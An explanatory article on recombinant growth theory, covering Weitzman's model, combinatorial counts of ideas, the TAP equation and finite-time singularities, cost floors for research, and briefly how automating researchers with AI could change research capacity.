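# Recombinant growth: whether combining old ideas gives rising returns to research, and what automated researchers would change

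## What does it mean to say that new ideas are combinations of old ones?

Recombinant growth is an economic theory of how new ideas arise and how quickly they can accumulate. It holds that people make new ideas largely by combining older ones, and that each new idea can then be used in further combinations. The American economist Martin Weitzman named the theory and modeled it mathematically in 1998. Economists care about it because they trace much of the long-run rise in living standards to new ideas, and because even a modest collection of ideas allows more combinations than anyone could ever try. They disagree about whether that abundance makes research more productive.

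The printing press combined ingredients that were mostly old by the 1440s. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, lists them as movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Printers in China and Korea had used movable type for centuries, and winemakers had used screw presses since Roman times. Johannes Gutenberg arranged the parts so that a screw press pushed paper evenly against inked metal letters, and he spent years experimenting with the metal and the ink before the pages came out clean.

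Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) illustrates how ideas combine with the example of an agricultural research station that develops better plant varieties by cross-pollinating the ones it has. Suppose such a station starts with 10 varieties of wheat, which allow 45 two-way crosses. If it has land to grow 50 crosses a season, it can try them all in one season, and progress is limited by the number of possible crosses. With 100 varieties, there are 4,950 possible crosses, which would take 99 seasons on the same land. The breeders are now limited by land and time, and have to choose which crosses to try. Weitzman concluded that growth in the whole economy is likewise ultimately limited by the work of making possible ideas usable, because possible ideas are plentiful.

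The varieties in the greenhouse stand for the *idea stock*, the useful ideas that people already know and can combine. Economists write this stock as A. A cross that nobody has grown stands for a *candidate idea*, a combination that someone could try but nobody has yet shown to work. Weitzman calls this a "seed idea". *Processing* is the work of turning a candidate idea into usable knowledge: choosing, developing and testing it, and absorbing the result. *Processing capacity* is how much of this work the available people, machines, money and time allow in a given period.

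*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on combinatorial models of innovation, retells another of Weitzman's examples, this one from industry. Thomas Edison had most of a light bulb but needed a filament. Each pairing of a material with the rest of the apparatus was a candidate idea, and Edison had to test thousands of them individually before one worked. The bulb then joined the stock of ideas, which made desk lamps, spotlights and headlights new candidate ideas.

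### Poincaré, Schumpeter and Romer

The view that new ideas are combinations of old ones is much older than the model in *Recombinant Growth*. The paper cites a 1908 essay by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré and *The Theory of Economic Development* by the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. Both wrote about combination, but they differed on what makes it difficult.

Poincaré is an awkward precursor to the theory. In the passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reproduces, he writes that "invention is discernment, choice", and denies that it consists in making new combinations of known mathematical entities. Anyone could make those, he thought, and they would be infinite in number and mostly of no interest. A lifetime would be too short for a mathematician to inspect them one by one, and he wrote that the useless ones never come to mind. So Poincaré thought selection was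 the rare thing, but he did not discuss whether it gets easier as mathematics grows.

Schumpeter's "new combinations" were combinations of productive means that entrepreneurs carried out: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of materials, or a new way of organizing an industry. He did not count them, but claimed that economic development comes from the people who carry them out, which takes a different talent from thinking of them.

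Paul Romer, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on ideas and growth, introduced the counting of combinations. In 1993 he observed that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set allow more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. Chemists have long searched through such combinations. Romer points out in *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth* that tin mixed with copper gave bronze, carbon mixed with iron gave steel, and in the late 1980s a mixture of copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen turned out to be a superconductor at temperatures far above what anyone had thought possible.

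Romer's encyclopedia essay, Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, estimates how much of the search remains. By Romer's count, choosing four of about 100 chemical elements and mixing them in simple whole-number proportions gives 330 billion recipes, which would take the world's laboratories nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. This figure is too high because it counts each recipe 24 times, once for every order in which its four elements can be listed. Without the duplicates, there are about 13.5 billion recipes, which would still take 37,000 years to test, so Romer's point holds.

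Romer concluded from such numbers that growth has room to continue even if only an extremely small fraction of the mixtures is valuable. *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, a study of AI and recombinant growth by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), opens with this passage. Romer's conclusion is about how many valuable mixtures exist, and it doesn't address how much work it takes to find them. If one recipe in a billion were valuable, the corrected list would hold about 13 valuable recipes, and laboratories that together tested a thousand a day at random would find one about every 2,700 years on average.

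### The idea production function

Economists usually describe research with a formula, the idea production function, in which combinations do not appear at all:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which new ideas arrive, say per year. L is research effort, usually the number of researchers, and A is the idea stock. The constant δ (delta) sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the output of new ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the output, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), a handbook chapter on these models, uses the simplest version, with λ equal to 1.

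Most of the dispute is about the exponent φ (phi), which describes the net effect of the existing stock of ideas on research productivity. Past ideas help research, as microscopes and X-ray crystallography did by making whole classes of later discovery possible. Jones calls this the standing-on-shoulders effect. Past ideas also make new ones harder to find, because researchers tend to find the obvious things first. Economists call this *fishing out*, and Jones compares it to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If the help outweighs the harm, φ is positive. At φ = 0.5, a fourfold increase in the idea stock doubles what each researcher produces in a year; at φ = −0.5, the same increase halves it. A value near zero could mean that both effects are small or that both are large and cancel out, and the formula can't distinguish between these cases.

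Any benefit from having more ideas to combine is therefore included in φ, along with all the other effects that φ captures. Agrawal and colleagues wanted to see the combinations separately, so they wrote a more detailed function that counts them explicitly and has the standard formula as a limiting case.

Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the percentage growth rate of the idea stock, δ L^λ / A^(1−φ). With research effort fixed, this rate falls as ideas accumulate if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is exactly 1 (exponential growth), and rises if φ is above 1 (*super-exponential* growth). The table starts each case at 100 ideas, with 10 new ones in the first year and the same number of researchers throughout.

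| Year | Linear (φ = 0) | Exponential (φ = 1) | Super-exponential (φ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 122 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 137 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 180 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 613 |
| 15 | 250 | 418 | 1.6 million |

The columns are hard to tell apart for the first three years, so one can learn little from a short run of data about which process produced it. After that they diverge sharply. In the last column, growth starts at 10% a year and reaches 61% by year 10. If the same case is computed continuously instead of in yearly steps, the idea stock becomes infinite in year 10, which economists call a singularity. This is best read as a sign that something outside the formula would have to interrupt this growth first.

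Growth can also stay exponential with φ below 1, provided research effort keeps growing. For the growth rate to hold steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^(1−φ). If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the stock of ideas then grows at λn/(1−φ). With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, for example, 2% annual growth in the number of researchers makes the stock of ideas grow by 4% a year. Growth fades when the number of researchers stops rising. This looks much like the recent past, in which, as Agrawal and colleagues note, even reduced growth has needed an exponentially growing number of research workers.

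Some models use A for the number of ideas and others for the level of productivity, and the estimate of φ depends on that choice. As long as productivity is some power of the number of ideas, as in Jones's 2004 chapter, switching between the two measures can change whether φ is above zero but not whether it is above 1. Whether φ is above 1 is therefore a more reliable test than whether it is above zero.

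### From combinations to rising returns

With these terms the argument for rising returns to research runs as follows:

1. New ideas are combinations of ideas already in the stock.
2. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the stock does.
3. Enough of those combinations are valuable.
4. People or machines can process them fast enough.
5. Therefore the returns to research rise as the idea stock grows.

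The conclusion has a weak and a strong version, which are easy to confuse. In the weak version, each researcher finds more new ideas per year than a predecessor did, which requires only that φ be positive. In the strong version, a fixed number of researchers raises the idea stock by a growing percentage every year. This requires φ above 1, and only this version gives super-exponential growth.

Few economists dispute that ideas combine, though how much of actual invention works this way is an empirical question. As ideas accumulate, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas, but this doesn't guarantee more good ideas. The number of good ideas grows only if the share of combinations that are valuable shrinks more slowly than the total grows. If there are ten times as many combinations but the share of good ones falls to a tenth, researchers have as many good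 ideas as before. When Romer presented his calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have replied that most of the combinations were surely like chicken ice cream. For research to become more productive, someone must also pick out the good combinations and make them work, without using so many resources that the gain disappears.

The dispute is mainly about how valuable the combinations are and how many can be processed. Weitzman accepted that candidate ideas are abundant but argued that processing capacity cannot keep up with them. Jones's 2022 paper puts more weight on value. He treats the productivity of each combination as a random draw from a distribution in which excellent draws are very rare, and shows that combinatorial growth in the number of evaluated recipes can just about offset that rarity, producing steady exponential growth. Both arguments are consistent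 with Romer's large numbers, but neither economist concludes that growth normally accelerates.

Optimists and pessimists about technology often address different parts of this argument. Agrawal and colleagues describe optimists as pointing to the ever-growing possibilities for combining knowledge, and pessimists as pointing to the growth record. In the United States, total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labor and capital do not explain, grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 0.40% a year between 2004 and 2014. Both observations can be true. The number of possible combinations supports the argument's second premise, while slow growth is evidence against its conclusion. If the premise is true and the conclusion is false, the argument must fail at a step between them.

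AI systems are products of research that can also do research. Automating researchers could increase the capacity to process combinations, though not the number of combinations that existing ideas allow. Software could predict which combinations are worth trying, and the research workforce could grow as fast as people can build and run the machines. Human research effort can't be expected to grow that way. *What if we could automate invention?*, by Matt Clancy, starts from the observation that progress seems to be getting harder while population growth slows. If AI systems find improvements that make AI systems better or cheaper, research effort (L) rises along with the stock of ideas (A), and growth can accelerate even if φ does not exceed 1. How fast AI could improve itself then depends on how quickly good combinations become scarcer and how much of the choosing and testing is still limited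 by experiments, chips and time.

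## How fast does the number of possible combinations grow?

The growth rate depends on how many ideas can go into one combination. If each combination joins exactly two, a stock of A ideas allows A(A−1)/2 combinations, because each idea can pair with A−1 others and halving the product removes the duplicates. For groups of m ideas, the count is A!/(m!(A−m)!), written C(A, m). If a combination can include any number of ideas, each idea is either in or out, so A ideas allow 2^A subsets.

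| Ideas | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 1.27 × 10^30 |
| 101 | 5,050 | 166,650 | 2.54 × 10^30 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 1.61 × 10^60 |

If the stock of ideas grows by 2% a year, the number of pairs grows by about 4% and the number of triples by about 6%, so both still grow exponentially. The number of subsets grows much faster. The 101st idea adds 100 pairs to the existing 4,950, but it doubles the number of subsets, because each old subset can either include the new idea or leave it out. If the number of ideas, N, grows exponentially, the number of subsets, 2^N, grows by a percentage that keeps rising, which is called *combinatorial growth*. Economists who write that combinations outgrow ideas can therefore mean pairs, as in Weitzman's wheat crosses, or subsets, as in Jones's recipes.

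### If trying a combination costs nothing

Suppose that every pair of ideas has a probability p of producing a new useful idea each year, and that trying it is free. A large stock has about A²/2 pairs, so

dA/dt = pA²/2

This is the idea production function with φ = 2 and constant research effort. Starting from A₀ ideas, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − pA₀t/2)

The denominator reaches zero, and the stock becomes infinite, at time 2/(pA₀). With 100 ideas and p = 0.001, that takes 20 years. The stock starts growing at 5 ideas a year and doubles in the first 10 years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 20 years. This is called *finite-time blow-up*, and it happens sooner with larger combinations. If triples also start by yielding 5 ideas a year, the stock becomes infinite after 10 years. With subsets of every size and the same starting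 rate, it takes about three and a half months, because each new idea doubles the rate at which further ideas arrive.

This calculation generously assumes that a pair that failed last year gets a fresh chance this year, and that a pair that has already succeeded can succeed again. Weitzman's model doesn't allow this. In its restatement of the model, *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) gives the number of new candidate ideas in each period as C(A(t), m) − C(A(t−1), m), which counts only the combinations that have just become possible.

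When ideas are combined in pairs, each idea added last year forms about A new pairs, and on average pA of them succeed. The number of new ideas is therefore multiplied by about pA each year. If pA stays below 1, each year adds fewer ideas than the last until none are added. If pA is above 1, the number added rises each year, and it rises faster as A grows. The table compares the two rules, starting with 100 ideas whose pairs nobody has tried yet.

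| Year | Every pair retried each year, p = 0.001 | Each pair tried once, p = 0.001 | Each pair tried once, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 105.0 | 150 |
| 2 | 111 | 105.5 | 211 |
| 3 | 118 | 105.5 | 322 |
| 5 | 133 | 105.5 | 1,990 |
| 7 | 154 | 105.5 | 2.0 million |

The first two columns have the same ideas and the same odds of success, but one becomes infinite in year 20 while the other stops after five or six new ideas. At p = 0.001, the once-only process needs about 1,000 ideas before growth can sustain itself. At p = 0.01 it needs only 100, which is where the last column starts. So having many possible pairs doesn't guarantee runaway growth, even if trying them takes no resources.

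Real research probably lies between the two rules. Chemists don't repeat a failed mixture every year, but they may come back to it with a better furnace. (One could also count the furnace as a third ingredient, which makes the second attempt a new combination.)

### The tinkering model and the TAP equation

The best-known runaway model comes from the economist Roger Koppl, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and two co-authors. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, use it to explain the Industrial Revolution. Their inventors are tinkerers who modify or combine whatever goods lie at hand:

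M_{t+1} − M_t = P × Σ α_i C(M_t, i)

M_t, the number of distinct types of goods at time t, stands in for the stock of ideas. C(M_t, i) is the number of possible groups of i goods, and Σ sums over group sizes. Groups of one represent modifications of a single good, such as a better axe, and groups of two represent inventions like the airplane, which combined a glider with an engine. P × α_i is the chance that a group of size i yields a new good worth producing. P sets the general level of success, and α_i falls as i rises because larger combinations are harder to get right. In practice, the sum stops at groups of four.

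In Koppl and colleagues' model, larger combinations are less likely to succeed, but the odds fall too slowly to offset the growth in the number of possible combinations. By their formula, a group of four goods is 16 times less likely to succeed than a modification of one good. But 50 goods allow 230,300 groups of four and only 50 modifications, so groups of four supply about 85% of the new goods. As M grows, the model behaves increasingly like an idea production function with φ = 4.

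Kauffman's broader theory concerns the *adjacent possible*, meaning everything that is one step away from what already exists. Nobody could have built the Space Shuttle before there were rockets, for example. Its central formula is the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible:

M_{t+1} = M_t(1 − μ) + Σ α_i C(M_t, i)

The new term is μ, the share of existing items that disappear each period, as buggies and harness shops did after the car arrived. Koppl and colleagues leave it out and model only the net increase. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) starts the sum at two, so that a single item doesn't count as a combination. One version also divides the odds by a constant for each extra ingredient.

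Both equations are meant to explain a very long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. Koppl and colleagues put world output per person at roughly 450 to 700 dollars a year (in 1990 prices) before the Industrial Revolution, 870 dollars in 1870 and more than 7,600 dollars in 2008. They think this takeoff needed no special cause. In their account, people have tinkered in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and a takeoff was bound to come somewhere at some time. Historians have instead credited it to Calvinism, England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and much else.

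### Which assumptions produce the explosion

Low odds of success delay the explosion but don't prevent it. If every combination succeeds, the number of items in Cortês and colleagues' equation grows from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38. If one in a hundred succeeds in each step, the explosion comes after 85 steps, and if one in ten thousand succeeds, it comes after 7,800. Making larger combinations harder has much the same effect. The explosion takes 18 steps if each extra ingredient cuts the odds tenfold, and 1,392 if each cuts them a thousandfold. The length of the flat stretch therefore depends on the odds of success, which nobody has measured independently, so the model can account for the shape of the curve but not for the date of the takeoff.

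Growth can still explode when old items are lost. Starting from two items with odds of one in a hundred, Cortês and colleagues find a critical loss rate of 0.5% per step. Everything disappears above that rate, but at 0.499% the explosion still comes after 504 steps. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, proved that a version in which combinations succeed and items vanish at random either explodes in finite time or dies out. In ten simulated runs that started with 10 items and a loss rate of 1% per step, seven exploded and three died out. This weakens Koppl and colleagues' claim that takeoff was certain, which depends on leaving losses out.

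Steel and colleagues prove that combining items in pairs is enough to produce the explosion, whereas modifying items one at a time gives exponential growth at most. The explosion depends on new items becoming ingredients, people continuing to try every combination, and the odds of success for a combination of a given size staying the same as the stock grows. If p in the pairs equation fell in proportion to 1/A, growth would only be exponential. Whether p falls this way depends on the quality of the combinations, which we can't determine by counting them.

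Retrying combinations matters less when success is common. Cortês and colleagues removed the repeats from the version in which every combination succeeds, and the sequence slowed only slightly, to 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17. But that version is far above the threshold for self-sustaining growth. In the pairs example, where one trial in a thousand succeeds, removing the repeats stopped growth.

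### Does the historical curve support the model?

Koppl and colleagues fit their model to world output from AD 1 to 2015, and the simulated curves follow the data reasonably well. The fit is weak evidence that combining ideas caused the growth, because the simulation has nine parameters, some taken from the economics literature and others chosen to make the curve fit. The simulation also takes population from historical estimates instead of predicting it. Population rose from 170 million to more than 7 billion over the period, mostly near the end, so part of the sudden rise in simulated output comes from the population data.

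The simulations begin in AD 1 with 50 or 88 goods, but Steel and colleagues, in a paper Kauffman also co-authored, suggest that people in Mesopotamia already had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier. So M can't be a literal count of goods, and is closer to a scale that the modelers adjust until the explosion comes at the right time.

Other models produce the same curve. The very simple model in Korotayev and Malkov's *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population and output between AD 1 and 1973. Steel and colleagues concede that an ordinary growth model would also produce the curve if outside causes, such as mass production and better transport, had raised the rate of innovation over a century or two.

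*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) reports that the TAP equation roughly fits the growing complexity of molecules since the early universe, of living species and of human tools, and takes this as a sign that the equation captures something fundamental. The fit could equally mean that the equation is flexible enough to match most things whose growth stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

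Patents are a harder test because they should reflect the combining of ideas, yet their number has not grown without limit in finite time. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, found that the number of US patents has grown exponentially for more than a century, while the number of distinct technology codes used to classify them grew only linearly until about 1980. They reproduce this pattern by treating patents as combinations of codes. A new patent doesn't add a code to combine, so the number of patents never becomes infinite. Combinatorial models can therefore describe both runaway and steady growth, depending on what the modeler counts as an ingredient, and a good fit to either is little evidence about whether research gets more productive.

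Even a long record of exponential growth wouldn't rule out a later explosion. Cortês and colleagues also study a version in which single items evolve quickly and combinations rarely succeed. The stock grows exponentially for about 200 steps and then explodes, with almost no sign of this in the earlier curve. The theory is therefore hard to refute with growth data, but past growth also can't be used to forecast an explosion.

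### What an infinite prediction means

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) made a famous forecast of this kind, that world population would reach infinity on November 13, 2026. It fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. In its equation, yearly growth is almost exactly proportional to the square of the population, as in the pairs equation. The typical error was about 7%, and the curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday.

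The equation worked well for three decades. It gives about 5.5 billion people for 1993, close to the true figure, but nearly 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Cohen told Gibbs that the equation left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. The failure probably wouldn't have surprised von Foerster. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and writes that von Foerster wanted to show that the trend could not last and that people should regulate population before scarcity limited it.

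The good fit did not establish the mechanism either. Bellina and colleagues derive the same curve by assuming that births are proportional to the number of possible pairs of people. But doubling a population quadruples the number of possible couples without, by itself, quadrupling the number of children. Something else, such as better technology, must have made growth accelerate, and it can't be identified from the shape of the curve.

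Bellina and colleagues point out that the stock becomes infinite only when time is continuous. In a model with yearly steps it is always finite, but the fourth step gives 10^38 items, more than any economy could make or test.

Some constraint outside the equation has to interrupt such growth, but not necessarily near the predicted date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette calculate that the population would become infinite in 2052, plus or minus ten years, but note that its growth rate had already peaked in 1970, about 80 years earlier. The predicted date also depends on the data used. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds the runaway pattern only between about 1700 and 2000, and its fitted curve reaches infinity in 2030. The paper also shows that a slightly different curve fits the data and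 has a population peak instead of an infinity.

For ideas, the most obvious missing constraint is the work of trying combinations. In the 20-year example, someone has to test 4,950 pairs in the first year. A week before the stock of ideas becomes infinite, it stands at 100,000, and people would have to test pairs at a rate of 5 billion a year, still without using any resources. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version of the TAP equation in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test, but leave it for later work. Weitzman's limit on processing is a constraint of this kind.

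## Why does growth stay steady in Weitzman's model?

In Weitzman's model, trying a combination costs money. Each year the economy spends a share s of its output Y on research and divides it among the candidate ideas that have just become possible. While candidates are scarce, more of them yield more new ideas, and growth speeds up. Later there are so many candidates that the research budget limits the number of new ideas. The budget is a fixed share of output, so it grows only as fast as the economy, and growth settles at a constant percentage rate.

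*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a numerical example of the switch. Suppose an economy starts with 100 ideas, testing a pair costs $1 million, and one pair in a hundred yields a useful idea. US output in 2020, $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million tests. That is enough to test all 1.6 million untested pairs in the fifth round, but not the 153 million in the sixth. An economy that spent its entire output on research would then get about 210,000 useful ideas a year, and having more pairs to choose from would not raise that number.

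### What a fixed budget can buy

In Weitzman's own version the switch is gradual, because researchers can spend more or less on each candidate. H is the number of new candidates, so each one receives sY/H. The function π gives the probability that a candidate works, which is zero if nobody spends anything on it and rises with spending, but at a diminishing rate. The number of new ideas is then

H × π(sY/H)

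Doubling both the number of candidates and the amount of money doubles the number of ideas, a property economists call constant returns. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, uses this property to restate Weitzman's research sector as one with two inputs. Doubling only one input gives less than twice as many ideas.

One formula with the right shape is π(x) = 1 − e^(−x/c), where π(x) is the chance that a candidate works, x is the spending on it, and c is a constant. Spending c gives a candidate a 63% chance of working, and spending another c raises the chance to 86%. In the table, c is $1 million, and a budget of $100 million is divided among different numbers of candidates.

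| Candidates | Spending on each | Chance that each works | Expected useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2 million | 86% | 43 |
| 100 | $1 million | 63% | 63 |
| 200 | $500,000 | 39% | 79 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 1% | 99.5 |
| 1 million | $100 | 0.01% | just under 100 |

Raising the number of candidates from 50 to 1,000 more than doubles the number of useful ideas, but raising it further to a million adds fewer than five. The first dollar spent on a candidate raises its chance of success the most, by π′(0), the slope of π at zero, which here is one in a million. With a huge number of candidates, researchers can spend nearly all their money at this rate but can't exceed it, so $100 million buys at most 100 ideas.

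In Weitzman's model, researchers never return to candidate ideas that fail. If they could, they would have even more candidates, and the economy would reach the same ceiling sooner.

### The cost of one useful idea

Tsur and Zemel rewrite the model in continuous time, which makes it possible to calculate what a useful idea costs. Let C′(A) be the number of new combinations that one more idea makes possible. For pairs it is A − 1/2, or roughly the size of the idea stock. New candidates then appear at the rate

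H = C′(A) × dA/dt

In continuous time, ideas create candidates and candidates become ideas at the same moment. If each new idea makes C′ candidates possible, one in C′ of them therefore has to succeed. The spending that gives a candidate this chance is π⁻¹(1/C′), where π⁻¹ is the inverse of π. For every useful idea there are C′ candidates to pay for, so the cost of one useful idea, which Tsur and Zemel call Φ (a capital phi, unrelated to the exponent φ), is

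Φ(A) = C′(A) π⁻¹(1/C′(A))

and the idea stock grows at the rate

dA/dt = sY/Φ(A)

The exponential formula above gives Φ = −c C′ ln(1 − 1/C′). If each idea makes two candidates possible, each candidate needs a 50% chance of working, which costs 0.69c per candidate and 1.39c in total. If each idea makes ten possible, a 10% chance is enough, which costs 0.105c per candidate and 1.05c in total. With a hundred, the total is 1.005c. The total keeps falling as the number of candidates grows, but it never goes below c, which is 1/π′(0), the cost per success when researchers spend all their money at the best rate.

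Privileggi (2013), in *Takeoff vs. Stagnation in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, uses a different formula, π(x) = βx/(βx + 1), where β measures research efficiency. Its cost floor is 1/β. The next table compares the two formulas with the same floor, c. The last column shows a variant of the exponential formula in which at most one candidate in a hundred works, however much researchers spend on each, though the first dollar is as productive as in the original formula.

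| Candidates per new idea (C′) | Ideas in stock, if combined in pairs | Cost, exponential formula | Cost, Privileggi's formula | Cost if at most 1% can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.39c | 2c | no budget is enough |
| 10 | 10.5 | 1.05c | 1.11c | no budget is enough |
| 100 | 100.5 | 1.005c | 1.01c | no budget is enough |
| 200 | 200.5 | 1.003c | 1.005c | 1.39c |
| 1,000 | 1,000.5 | 1.0005c | 1.001c | 1.05c |

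Recombination therefore raises the returns to research in this model, but only for a while. With the exponential formula, an economy with about ten ideas has already gained almost all of the benefit, and any number of further combinations would cut the cost of an idea by only another 5%. The 1% ceiling makes the phase of rising returns start later and last longer. Below about 100 ideas, growth eventually stops whatever the budget, as it did in the costless process when one pair in a hundred worked. Above that number, the cost of an idea falls to the same minimum as before.

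### The long-run growth rate

Once the cost is at its floor, each unit of research spending yields π′(0) new ideas, however many already exist. In the idea production function, this means φ is zero if research effort is measured in money. The idea stock still grows exponentially rather than linearly, because new ideas raise output and the larger output pays for more research.

Output is Y = F(K, AL), where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers, which Tsur and Zemel hold constant. Each idea makes every worker more productive, and twice as much capital with twice as many ideas gives twice the output. If the economy spends a share s_K of output on new capital and a share s_A on research, its long-run growth rate is

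g = F(s_K, s_A L π′(0))

In the long run, capital and ideas both grow at the rate g, which means their yearly additions, s_K Y and s_A Y π′(0), must equal gK and gA. So K = s_K Y/g and A = s_A Y π′(0)/g. Substituting these into the production function and using constant returns gives Y = (Y/g) × F(s_K, s_A L π′(0)). Y cancels, leaving g = F(s_K, s_A L π′(0)).

The growth rate therefore depends on how much the economy invests in capital and research, how many ideas each unit of research spending produces, and how much output F gives for a given amount of capital and knowledge. The number of workers matters because an idea costs the same to find whether ten people or ten million use it.

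In an example from Privileggi's 2013 paper, output is the square root of the product of K and AL, L is 1 and π′(0) is 0.0124, so producing an idea takes at least 81 units of output. An economy that spends 14% of output on capital and 14% on research then grows by about 1.6% a year. Doubling the research share would raise growth to 2.2%.

The formula no longer includes the number of combinations, so g is the same whether people combine ideas in pairs or in triples. With ten ideas and the exponential formula, an idea costs about 6% more than its floor if people combine pairs and about 1% more if they combine triples, but both gaps close as the stock of ideas grows.

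In the long run, returns to research are constant per dollar but rise per researcher, if research employs workers and machines in the same proportions as the rest of the economy. A constant share of output then pays for a constant number of researchers, who have more knowledge and equipment every year. Their yearly output of ideas grows in proportion to the stock of ideas. Measured per researcher, φ is therefore 1, which satisfies the weak version of rising returns but not the strong one.

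### When the economy chooses its research budget

Weitzman takes the shares spent on capital and research as given. In Tsur and Zemel's extension, a planner chooses them to make people as well off as possible over time, discounting future well-being at a rate ρ (rho) that measures impatience. A competitive economy would reach the same result if a regulator taxed households to pay for research and made the ideas free to all firms.

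In the long run the planner keeps both shares constant, so Weitzman's assumption is compatible with good planning. Before that, an economy with a lot of capital and few ideas spends all its output on research and lives off its capital. One with many ideas and little capital does no research until it has built up more capital. Both economies then reach what Tsur and Zemel call the turnpike, a path on which the next unit of spending earns as much in research as in capital, and ideas and capital grow together.

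Growth lasts only if investing pays well enough to overcome people's impatience. If output is θK^α(AL)^(1−α), where θ sets the scale and α is the weight of capital, the long-run return on investment is

r = θα × [((1−α)/α) × Lπ′(0)]^(1−α)

The economy can keep growing if r is above ρ, and then it grows at the rate (r − ρ)/σ, where σ (sigma) measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. In Privileggi's example, r is 5.6%, ρ is 4% and σ is 1, so the growth rate is 1.6%. If ρ were 6%, growth would eventually stop because more research would not be worth paying for, even though there would always be more combinations to try.

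An economy that meets this condition can still stagnate if it starts with too little capital. Privileggi calculates how much it needs. With 1.86 ideas, it needs 571 units of capital, and with 2.24 ideas it needs 434. The requirement falls toward zero as the stock approaches 2.57 ideas. (These can't be literal counts of ideas.)

This trap exists because candidates are scarce when there are few ideas. At 1.86 ideas, a useful idea costs nearly four times the floor. At that price, machines give a poor economy a better return than research, so it invests in machines first. But the return on machines falls as it adds more, and it can fall to ρ before research becomes attractive, at which point people stop investing. So the number of combinations matters at the start, when it can determine whether growth begins.

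Tsur and Zemel suggest that outside investment could rescue an economy that lacks only capital. An economy whose long-run return is too low needs deeper changes, such as less corruption or better protection of property. How a country organizes research may also matter. Privileggi and Ramello (2008), in *IPRs, Knowledge Production, and Endogenous Growth*, replaced the model's publicly funded research sector with a monopoly and found that the economy reaches the same long-run path under some conditions and stagnates otherwise.

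### How much depends on the cost floor

The floor exists only if π′(0) is finite, which Privileggi lists as an explicit assumption. If π(x) were √(x/c) at low spending per candidate, the slope at zero would be infinite, and spreading the same budget over a hundred times as many candidates would yield ten times as many ideas. The cost of a useful idea would be c/C′, which falls toward zero as C′ grows. A fixed research budget would then be enough for exponential growth, and if the budget grew with output, the growth rate would rise without limit.

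A finite slope is the more believable assumption, because nobody can test an alloy for a millionth of a cent. If every trial has some minimum cost, researchers will leave most candidates untried and spend a sensible amount on each of the rest, as in the example with $1 million tests. The average cost per success still has a minimum that it cannot fall below.

The assumption that the cost floor stays constant is harder to defend. In Weitzman's basic model, a dollar spent on candidates is as likely to produce a success when the economy has a million ideas as when it had a thousand. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives reasons why the odds might change in either direction. Ideas that are themselves elaborate combinations may be harder to combine, while new tools might make good combinations easier to find. Weitzman considered such cases too. Growth can halt if combining gets harder and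 ideas are important enough to the economy, and it can become infinite if combining gets easier. With a constant population, then, steady growth requires the cost of making candidates work to settle at a constant level, and the abundance of combinations doesn't explain why it would.

In Weitzman's long run, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, but the evidence on this is disputed. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that research input has risen while its results have fallen, which suggests that the minimum effort needed for each new idea has been rising. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, contrasts this finding with newer work by Teresa Fort and colleagues that calls it into question.

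Steady growth also depends on output rising in proportion to ideas and capital. If both doubled and output less than doubled, the research budget would grow more slowly than the stock of ideas, and growth would fade. The model assumes this proportionality in its production function, since combining ideas does not guarantee it.

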